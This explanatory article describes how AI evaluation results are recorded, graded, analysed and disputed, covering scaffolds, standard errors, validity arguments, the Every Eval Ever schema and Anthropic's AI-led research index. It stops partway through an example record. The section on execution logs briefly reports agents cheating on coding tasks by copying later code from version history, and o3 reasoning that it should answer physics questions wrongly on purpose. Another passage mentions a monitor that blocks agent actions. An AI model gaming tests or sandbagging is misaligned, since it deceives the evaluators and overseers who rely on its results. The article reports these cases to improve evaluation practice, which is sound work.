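# Recording, attributing and challenging the results of AI evaluations

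## From a model's answer to a published score

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. Someone gives the system a set of questions or tasks, a person or a piece of software grades what it produces, and the grades are combined into a figure such as "62% correct". AI developers publish these figures when they release a model, and outside organisations and government institutes publish their own. In an automated evaluation, software grades each answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, has published a guide to this method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the likely starting point for new evaluators because it is cheap to repeat at scale.

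A published score depends on much more than the model. LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the different software that testers used to run the exam. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell that the other exists. Anyone who relies on a score therefore has a practical reason to care how people record evaluations, establish whose result a score is, and correct scores that are wrong.

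### One item, from task to grade

The steps are easiest to follow in a small invented case. A developer wants to know how well its new language model, Model M, repairs faults in software. It picks a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading them, and this benchmark has 100 tasks. Each question or task in an evaluation is an *item*. (Other writers call it a task, a problem, a sample or a test item.)

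One of the 100 items concerns a program for booking meeting rooms that wrongly refuses a booking starting at 10:00 if another ends at 10:00. The item consists of the program's files, a two-sentence description of the fault, and 14 tests that are hidden from the model. Two of the tests fail on the faulty program. The other 12 already pass. They check, for example, that the program still refuses bookings that overlap. A repair succeeds if all 14 tests pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from real faults in Python projects, uses the same kind of rule.

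A task's description may not match the tests used to grade it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends that two experts working independently should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and that the task's writers should keep a reference solution that passes every test. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found such a mismatch. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests checked only one location, a model could do the work properly and still fail.

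The model next receives a text called the *prompt*. It contains the item's description and usually some standing instructions, for example to think step by step or to put the final answer on the last line. There is no agreed wording, even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and found that each used a different prompt template. The default temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, was 0.0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the last. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on so short a test.

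The prompt then goes to the model, but the name "Model M" doesn't fully specify what is being tested. A developer may offer several versions under one name, and many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. If other companies also host the model, the choice of host matters too. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance.

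A language model by itself only produces text. To open and change files, it needs a *scaffold*, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop around the model that let it act. In the booking task, the scaffold gives Model M three tools, which read files, edit files and run commands. The loop feeds the result of each step back to the model until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit of 50 steps. The developer chose those tools and that limit. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%.

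The *harness* is the software that runs the items, calls the model, keeps the record and applies the grading. (Anthropic calls this the evaluation harness and calls the scaffold the "agent harness", so "harness" alone can mean either.) The harness also sets up the computer on which the model works and allots its memory and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that these settings can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. The operators of Terminal-Bench followed that study's method when they reset the time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0 of their benchmark, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

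The harness now starts a *run*, which is one execution of an item, or of the whole evaluation, by one system under one configuration. Model M lists the files, opens the one that compares booking times, replaces a "less than or equal to" with a "less than", runs the program once and writes that it has repaired the fault. The harness saves every step in the *log*, the full machine-made record of the run, including its inputs, steps, outputs, settings, errors and grading. The *transcript* is the part of the log that shows what the model was told, what it wrote and what its tools returned. It includes the model's closing statement that the fault is gone, but whether that is true depends on the state of the files, which the tests examine.

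A *grader* turns an output into a score for the item. It may be a fixed rule, a person, or a *judge model*, which is another AI model that scores the output. The developer in this case uses a fixed rule, the 14 tests. The output passes all of them, so the item score is 1.

The grader could have been wrong in either direction. If a hidden test calls a function by a name that appears in the original programmers' repair but not in the description, a correct repair that lacks that name will fail. This is a *false fail*, a correct answer scored as a failure. A *false pass* is an incorrect answer scored as a success. For example, if one booking ends and the next begins at 10:00 in every test, a patch that handles only 10:00 will pass all 14.

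### Sixty-two in a hundred

The harness repeats the process for the other 99 items. Model M passes 62 of the 100, and the developer reports 62%. The word *score* can mean either the number a grader gives one item or a figure computed from many such numbers.

Even this arithmetic involves choices. The developer ran each item once, but it could have run each one three times and counted an item as solved if any run succeeded, or only if all three did. If a model succeeds in 75% of its runs on an item, the chance that the item counts as solved is about 98% under the first rule and about 42% under the second. The developer also had to decide which items to include in the total. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Some runs also fit no rule written in advance, such as one that crashed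 halfway or one in which the model found the answer online, and somebody must then make a *ruling* on how to count them.

The usual measure of how far chance could have moved the 62% is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that score either 0 or 1, where p is the share of passes and n the number of items:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.62 × 0.38 / 100 ) ≈ 0.049

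For a model that passed 62 of 100 items, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 52% to 72%. The formula is an approximation that improves as the number of items grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that with fewer than a few hundred items it usually makes the error bars too small. The difference is slight in this example, where Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives about 52% to 71%. The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model passed all 100 items, its standard error would be zero, which would wrongly imply that it could never fail an item.

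The standard error of 4.9 points indicates how much the percentage would move if someone drew another hundred items. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical set of similar items. The standard error also includes the model's own inconsistency, because Model M might fail an item tomorrow that it passes today. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a pass rate based on one run per item varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces the variation from the model's inconsistency, but only adding items reduces the variation from the choice of items.

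A reader who cares only about these 100 items needs a different error bar. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar items. The simple formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but it gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy because nobody is drawing new items.

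When items resemble one another, a standard error that treats them as independent is too small. If the 100 faults came from only ten programs, a model that handled one program well would tend to pass all ten of that program's items, so the benchmark would provide less independent evidence than its length suggests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

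Comparing two models requires even more care. Suppose a rival model passes 66 of the same 100 items. An analyst who has only the two percentages would calculate a standard error of 6.8 points for the four-point difference, so the lead may well be luck. An analyst who has both models' item-by-item scores can compare the models on each item. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 4.8 points, which still does not settle which model is better. Published percentages do not include the item scores needed for this calculation.

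No version of the standard error accounts for mistakes that affect the whole evaluation. Suppose six of Model M's 38 failures were false fails, because the hidden tests required names that the descriptions never mentioned. The correct score would then be 68%. A benchmark of 400 items with the same proportion of bad tests would halve the standard error, but the reported score would be just as wrong. Similarly, if a wrong setting made the host cut off every long answer, the model would look weaker on all the hard items, and the standard error would not reflect this.

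Mistakes of this kind can be far larger than 4.9 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the benchmark was repaired and the evaluators switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold and the grading changed together, it is unclear how much of the 53-point increase came from each. The low score was also investigated by the model's own developer. Still, a standard error on the 42% would not have revealed any of the faults.

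### The published sentence

The developer of Model M now writes in its launch announcement that "Model M repairs 62% of real software faults." This sentence includes the model's name and the percentage but omits the prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the three tools, the 50-step limit, the memory allowance, the single run per item, the number of items, and any decisions about crashed runs.

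Omissions like these are normal in public reporting. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with a minimal set of details needed to reproduce it, such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Reports can also name the benchmark imprecisely. In one of their examples, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is actually the accuracy on one subset of a 500-problem version of that benchmark, as reported by a company that compiles model comparisons.

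"Repairs 62% of real software faults" is also a *conclusion*, a claim that goes beyond the score and needs its own evidence. The tests showed that Model M passed 62 of 100 chosen items under one configuration, not that it would do as well on other people's software.

People still act on such sentences. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. In the invented case, the developer's managers see the 62% and decide to sell Model M as a tool that repairs software without supervision. Regulators rely on evaluations too. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*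 lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement.

Suppose one buyer of Model M runs the same 100 items and gets 49%, compared with the developer's 62%. The developer's figure is a *first-party* result, produced by the maker of the system, and the buyer's is a *third-party* result, produced by someone independent of the maker. Because both used the same items, the choice of items cannot explain the 13-point gap. To explain it, the buyer has to find out what the developer's harness recorded during its runs and whether anyone outside the company can see those records. The buyer also has to establish which model version, scaffold and settings produced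 the 62%, and who is responsible for the figure. If the figure then looks wrong, the buyer needs to know how to dispute it, what evidence a challenge would require, and who would have to correct the announcement.

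## What the machine recorded and what someone concluded from it

The developer of Model M reports 62%, and the buyer gets 49%. They may disagree about what happened during their runs or about what the runs mean. Reading the logs settles a disagreement about what happened. If the developer's harness allowed 50 steps and the buyer's allowed only 30, each log records its limit. But the developer and buyer could agree on every line of both logs and still disagree about whether Model M "repairs real software faults", because neither log contains the answer.

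A *recorded* fact is something software wrote to the log by a fixed procedure during the run, such as a prompt, a command, the output of a test or the time of an error. To check it, someone looks at the log and confirms that the harness worked and that nobody altered the file afterwards. Checking a conclusion requires evidence from outside the log. Scores calculated by a fixed rule are close to recorded facts, because anyone with the log can apply the rule again and should get the same number.

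Judge models make it harder to distinguish what was recorded from what was concluded. When a judge model reads an answer and writes "pass", the log records that it wrote "pass". The verdict is a conclusion about the answer, and it may be wrong even if the log is accurate.

### How metrology and testing laboratories draw the line

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for what an instrument shows and what someone reports. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines both in the third edition of its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM3). JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.1 indication* defines an *indication* as a "quantity value provided by a measuring instrument or a measuring system", such as the position of a pointer on a dial or a number on a display. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.9 measurement result* defines a *measurement result* as the values that someone assigns to a measurand,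 plus whatever else is known that helps to interpret them. The *measurand* is the quantity someone intends to measure. A result usually consists of one value and its uncertainty.

The indication and the measurand can be different kinds of quantity. The sensor in an electrical thermometer gives a resistance in ohms, but its user wants a temperature in degrees. Calibration makes it possible to get the temperature from the resistance. IAS (2022), a US accreditation body, reprints the vocabulary's definition of calibration, in which the laboratory first relates the instrument's indications to known values from measurement standards, then uses that relation to get a measurement result from an indication.

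In the booking task, the code the test command returns when it finishes is an indication. "Model M solves 62% of such tasks, with a 95% interval from 52% to 72%" has the form of a measurement result. The analogy with measurement is weakest on calibration. Evaluators can run the hidden tests on a repair they know to be correct and on the original faulty program, which checks the grader at two points. But no model is known to repair exactly 62% of software faults, so evaluators have no standard for calibrating the benchmark as a whole.

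Under the vocabulary's previous edition, "measurement result" could mean the indication, an uncorrected value or a corrected value, depending on the context. The third edition changed the definition because a result is complete only when its uncertainty is stated. JCGM still accepts a number alone where the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose, but an uncertainty of ten points either way is not negligible to someone choosing between two models.

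Testing laboratories also have a rule for claims that go beyond the result. It is clause 7.8.7 of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which calls such claims "opinions and interpretations". The clause appears in EA's *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using EN ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026). EA, or European co-operation for Accreditation, is the association of the national bodies that accredit laboratories in Europe. Only people whom the laboratory has authorised for the purpose may release an opinion. The laboratory must document the basis for the opinion, rest it on results from the tested item and clearly identify it as an opinion in the report. If staff give an opinion in conversation with the customer, the laboratory must keep a record of the conversation. (The standard has a separate rule on complaints.)

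Under EA's definition, an opinion uses professional knowledge and judgement to extend test results "beyond the scope of the result or the item under investigation". The standard treats this separately from a *statement of conformity*, which compares a result with a fixed limit under a stated decision rule. In EA's example, a laboratory measures nitrogen and microbiological activity in soil from a field. It makes a statement of conformity when it compares the figures with a published table and reports that the soil meets the criteria for a certain crop. The laboratory then adds that the field can probably support the crop for another two years before it needs fertiliser. This is an opinion, and the laboratory has to justify it by explaining what expertise it used and what other factors it considered.

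The 14 hidden tests in the booking task likewise produce a statement of conformity, whereas "Model M is ready to work unsupervised" is an opinion. The standard's duties to authorise, document and label an opinion usually don't apply to a developer's launch announcement, because it is rarely the report of an accredited laboratory. EA also expects a laboratory to show that its qualified staff reach consistent opinions from the same results. An AI developer could run the same check by giving several analysts the same logs and comparing their conclusions.

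### Five statements from one log

The log of Model M's evaluation could lead someone to make any of these statements, each of which claims more than the one before:

1. The test command for the booking task exited without error.
2. Model M repaired the booking fault.
3. Model M repairs about 62% of faults like the hundred in the benchmark.
4. Model M can repair faults in a customer's own software without supervision.
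5. Model M is safe to release.

Only the statement about the test command appears in the log. From 1992 onwards, Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, developed a method for examining the steps that lead from this kind of record to a decision. Kane held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. In his method, whoever proposes an interpretation or use should write out the inferences it depends on (the interpretation/use argument) and then weigh the evidence for each (the validity argument). Four inferences recur in his work: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. They correspond to the four steps between the statements about Model M.

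**Scoring** is the step from "the test command exited without error" to "Model M repaired the booking fault". This assumes that the grading rule captures what counts as success and that the harness applied it correctly. Supporting evidence would include a reference solution, agreement between experts, and wrong solutions that fail the tests. The evaluator also needs to know that the model did not interfere with the tests, since a command that runs no tests may also exit without error.

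**Generalisation** is the step from the outcomes on a hundred items to the claim about "faults like the hundred in the benchmark". It assumes that the items are a fair sample of some larger set and that the sample is big enough. The evidence for it is an account of how the benchmark's makers chose the items, repeated runs, and a standard error that allows for similarities between items. If the makers kept only faults with short descriptions, the 62% applies only to faults with short descriptions.

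**Extrapolation** goes from benchmark-like faults to the customer's own software. It assumes that performance on the benchmark predicts performance in use. To support this, the evaluator needs results from actual use, or at least a comparison of the two kinds of work. A larger benchmark of the same type isn't enough. The customer's programs may be in another language and have no tests, and the people describing them may not know what is wrong. Scholars at Princeton, commenting on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark evaluations, ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve measures of reliability. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and outcomes in deployment.

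Testing laboratories face the same difficulty. EA describes a calibration laboratory that checks a device at three points and knows the device is nonlinear. The laboratory advises the customer never to extrapolate beyond the tested range and to allow extra uncertainty between the points. Sometimes a written rule permits extrapolation. In another of EA's examples, a fire laboratory follows a published specification to extend its results from the wooden doors it burned to thicker doors. The buyer of Model M has no such specification for extending a public benchmark score to its own payroll system.

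**Decision** is the step from "can repair a customer's software" to "is safe to release". It assumes that releasing the model will do acceptably little harm, given what it can do and how it fails. Kane illustrated this kind of inference with an algebra test that a college uses to send some students straight to calculus and others to a remedial course. Even if the test measured algebra perfectly, the policy would fail if students learned no algebra in the remedial course. For Model M, a decision-maker needs to know how much harm a wrong repair would do, whether anyone would notice it, and what else someone with bad intentions could do with the model. The hundred coding tasks provide almost no evidence about the last of these.

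A failure at an early step undermines everything that depends on it, but sound early steps don't guarantee that later ones are sound. Even with a flawless grader and ten thousand items, the customer's software would still be untested.

### One set of item records, two kinds of accuracy

Statistics can make the generalisation step precise. In the terms used by *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), the step goes from benchmark accuracy to generalized accuracy. An analyst can estimate both from the same item records, and the two estimates are often nearly equal, but their uncertainties differ.

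Model M shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the developer runs each of the 100 items four times instead of once. Suppose also that the model always solves 50 items, never solves 26, and solves the remaining 24 half the time. Its true accuracy on this benchmark is then 50 + 12 = 62%. Write pᵢ for the chance of solving item i, n for the number of items, K for the number of runs per item, and V for the variance of the pᵢ across items. The two standard errors are:

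benchmark accuracy: √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n²K) ) = √( 6 / 40,000 ) ≈ 0.012

generalized accuracy: √( V/n + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n²K) ) = √( 0.1756/100 + 6/40,000 ) ≈ 0.044

The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 64% for these hundred items and from about 53% to 71% for the population. More runs per item would shrink the width of the benchmark interval towards zero but narrow the population interval only slightly, because V/n wouldn't change. The developer in the original example ran each item only once, so no one can tell from its log which failures were consistent and which were bad luck.

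*scBench* (2026) tests AI agents on the analysis of gene activity in single cells. It runs each of its 394 evaluations three times per model, averages the three outcomes, and treats the 394 averages as independent observations. The confidence interval therefore reflects the variation between evaluations, as it should for an estimate of generalized accuracy. *scBench* defends the assumption of independence by arguing that the evaluations use different datasets and prompts.

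NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, calls simple averaging of this kind "regression-free" and compares it with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a technique that other sciences use widely and AI evaluators rarely do. In its simplest form, a model of this type for right-or-wrong answers is:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = aₘ + uᵢ, where uᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

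Here p is the chance that AI model m answers item i correctly, aₘ is the model's ability, and uᵢ is how easy the item is. A model with an ability of 0.5 has a 62% chance on an item of average difficulty (u = 0), an 18% chance on a hard one with u = −2, and a 92% chance on an easy one with u = 2. Averaging p over the distribution of u gives the model's generalized accuracy. The analyst uses the statistical model to infer ability and difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers, and never observes either directly.

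NIST tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 large language models, using GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the intervals were widest with the simple average with one standard error formula, narrower with the regression-free method with several runs per item, and narrowest with the mixed model. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the results can justify the claim that Model A beats Model B on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond without justifying the same claim about similar science questions.

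The mixed model gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, for example that item difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST claims the advantage only when the model is well specified, and the method offers some ways to check its assumptions. It also reveals patterns that an average hides. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. NIST offers two possible explanations: different questions may be difficult for people and for language models, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The models' answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

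On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on questions about whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered a given penguin question more consistently from run to run than a given logic question, but the penguin questions varied more in difficulty. The averages don't show these differences, which matter to someone who needs dependable answers to one recurring question.

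The choice of statistical model can also change how strong a finding looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. A paper-by-paper comparison of GPT-5.2 with the top-rated human reviewer on factual correctness gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for calling a difference significant. A mixed model of the individual review items from the same data gave a p-value below 0.001. A reader who sees only the second figure would reasonably think the evidence stronger than one who sees only the first, so the choice of analysis needs its own justification.

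### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It puts the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. These figures use a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

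The 26% figure depends on several judgements. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages. Suppose an engineer wrote in one that "Claude ran the whole ablation overnight". The message records only what the engineer chose to write, which may leave out an hour spent correcting Claude's plan. Anthropic then used its own models to rate the work on the scale. Each rating is a model's conclusion about how people and AI shared a task, and the 26% was calculated from those ratings. Anyone with the ratings could check the calculation, but that wouldn't show whether the ratings were right.

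According to the same publication, Anthropic's online monitor, which checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. This is a simpler kind of number, because software can count blocks without further judgment. Saying that the rate is low because the agents behaved well, or because the monitor missed actions it should have blocked, is again a conclusion.

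The 26% still has some value. If the same model rated the February and August records with the same instructions, constant leniency would raise both figures, so it could not easily explain such a steep rise by itself. A change in what employees wrote down would be harder to rule out. To test the ratings, Anthropic could ask the people who did the work to rate a sample of it without seeing the model's answers, or let outsiders rate the same records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these metrics.

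Anthropic assessed separately whether its research has become much faster, which a reader might infer from the index. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, the company found its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In July, Anthropic had likewise judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

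The two findings are compatible, because a share of work does not determine the speed of research. Suppose the 26% referred to working time and all of that work took no time. If the other 74% continued at the old pace, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made the other 74% go 1.5 times as fast, research would go just over twice as fast. People can also slow the work. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

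Other evidence points to a larger effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, inferred from this count that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. Software can count merged lines, but Kwa's inference also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and it relies on standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. A researcher's output is also different from the pace of research, which depends on computing power for experiments as well.

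METR (2026) has challenged Anthropic's own inferences too, finding that the research-automation section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It could argue that the answers were poor evidence about risk without disputing any of them.

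For the August report, METR had access to a private version and extensive other non-public data, and still partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace many of the steps to METR's conclusions.

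### The objection that every measurement contains theory

A philosopher of science might object that no record is free of interpretation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this in 1906 with a laboratory visitor who sees a man watching a small iron bar with a mirror attached swing back and forth. The man explains that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, but the visitor, who doesn't know the theory, couldn't have told that from anything in the room. Similarly, "the test command exited without error" depends on the convention that programs return zero when they finish normally and on somebody's idea of which 14 tests amount to a repair, and a different designer would have logged different things.

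The objection is correct, so we can't define a record as something free of interpretation. But we can still use the distinction to identify who must justify each claim. If someone doubts the exit code, the operator of the harness has to show that the software recorded it properly. The benchmark's designers must justify the claim that passing 14 tests amounts to a repair, and the analyst must justify applying the 62% to a wider population. Whoever says "safe to release" has to defend a view about consequences, and can't leave that to the person who maintains the harness.

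Theory also matters differently at each step. The developer and the buyer of Model M both accept the convention about exit codes, but they may disagree about how benchmark performance relates to performance in use. If they came to doubt the exit codes, they could examine the harness. A judge model is harder to examine because much of the theory it applies is not written down. Its operator can publish the instructions and the scale but can't fully explain why the model rated one task AL3 and another AL4, so the operator has to justify the ratings by comparing them with independent judgements.

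### STREAM and the duty to show the steps

The steps from result to conclusion matter most when the conclusion concerns a dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio): A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* proposes a standard for reporting evaluations of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies, and includes "gold standard" examples and a three-page template for developers to fill in.

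The standard is meant to make public what an evaluation tests, how the developer conducted it and how the results informed decisions. A table of scores leaves out the last of these. In its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, for instance, Anthropic states that it treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making weapons that already exist. Treating a model as having a capability is a decision about precautions, and a developer may make it without having shown that the model has the capability. To evaluate that decision, a reader needs to know which results led to it, what result would have led to a different one, and how much was expert judgement.

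STREAM is also meant to help outsiders identify whether a model report gives enough detail to assess how rigorous the evaluations were. This tests disclosure, and a developer could disclose every step and still draw a poor inference from a weak test. A report could also be too brief for anyone to check, even though its inference is sound. Critics of such a report can fairly say that the developer has not justified its conclusion, but they don't yet have grounds for saying that it is false.

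## What an evaluation log has to contain

If both harnesses saved the step limit, someone comparing the logs could quickly see that the developer of Model M allowed 50 steps and the buyer only 30. Otherwise, the two sides would have to rerun the evaluation under different limits until the scores matched, and even a match would only suggest that the limit caused the difference.

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act with little human help. Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, the execution is what it then does, and the outputs are the agent's submission and how the grader scores it.

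### Inputs, execution and outputs

The inputs are the information and rules that the agent received. In the booking task, they include the description of the fault, the program's files, the three tools, the 50-step limit and any standing instructions from the model's provider. Because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider, the agent's exact input can be hard to reconstruct. It helps if the harness saves the final text it sent to the model, not just the templates used to produce it. That text may still lack instructions that the provider adds afterwards.

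The pieces can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which instructions about when to decline a question clashed with the scaffold's prompts and lowered accuracy. A reader who saw only the score would think the model didn't know the answers.

The execution is everything that happens in the scaffold's loop: the model's text and reasoning, its tool calls, and the outputs and error messages that come back. A run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands.

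The log should keep the agent's commands, error messages and reasoning, because they show how it got its result. Some agents have passed coding tasks by looking up a later version of the program in its version history. Readers need the commands to distinguish this from a repair the agent worked out itself, since the final files would look the same. Error messages can show that a capable model failed because of its tools. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. The model's reasoning may reveal an intention before the model acts on it. For example, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well.

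The first output to record is the reason the run ended. The agent may have decided it was finished, or it may have hit a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap. A model that ran out of time on the booking task and one that submitted a bad repair both score 0, but a buyer would respond to those failures differently.

Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, since grading can introduce errors. The input is the exact text or files the grader received, which may differ from what the model produced. The rubric is the rule the grader applied, which may be an answer key, a set of tests or the instructions to a judge model. The decision is the verdict on the item. For the booking task, the harness would save the repaired files, the version of the 14 tests and the result of each test. With all three, a reader can repeat the grading without running the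 model again. For example, the fault in the CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" is obvious once the answer and the expected value appear side by side.

The parts of the log a reader needs depend on the question. To see what an agent was capable of during a run, a reader may need only the record of its execution. To decide whether the agent cheated, the reader also needs the full instructions and constraints, because looking up an answer online is cheating only if the rules prohibited it.

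### The Every Eval Ever schema

Every harness saves these things in its own format, if it saves them at all. *Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and a public repository of results in that format. Batzner and colleagues developed it with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110 more. The format is a *schema*, a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. A field was included only if some existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future.

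Each record describes one run of an evaluation on one model. Its first block, source metadata, identifies who produced the result and gives the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. The contributor also marks whether the result came from running the evaluation or from a document such as a paper or leaderboard. The record has separate fields for the date the evaluation ran and the date the record was created, but only the second is required.

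The model block gives the model's identifier and the means of access. The contributor names the hosting platform if the model is reached over the internet, or the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and its version if it runs on the evaluator's own machines. Outputs can depend on the host or engine version, so a reader needs this block to know whether two results for "Model M" came from the same model and setup.

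Generation settings include the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and the stop sequences, which are strings of characters that end the model's output. For an agent, the block can also hold the tools, limits and sandbox configuration. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out and the record shows it as absent, because filling in a default would make a guess look like a recorded fact.

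The results block contains the scores and the information needed to interpret them. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many coding tests. The record therefore includes whether higher or lower scores are better, the range of possible scores and, where available, the score's uncertainty. If a judge model did the grading, the block can also include the judge's name and instructions.

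The item-level data are optional and go in a companion file with one line per item. A line can hold the prompt, the reference answer, the model's output or full sequence of tool calls, the score, the time taken and any error. It can also hold a *hash*, a short code computed from the prompt and the reference answer. Two records with the same hash almost certainly concern the same question, even if the evaluators numbered their questions differently. The published list of item-level fields includes how the harness extracted the answer and how the answer scored, but it has no field for a judge model's reasons. Someone could therefore follow the schema exactly and leave out part of the grading record that Kirgis and colleagues want.

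The schema requires only seven top-level fields, and the generation settings aren't among them. Each run gets a random identifier rather than one based on its settings, because two runs with identical settings can give different results.

### A record for Model M

A shortened and slightly simplified record of the developer's run might look like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
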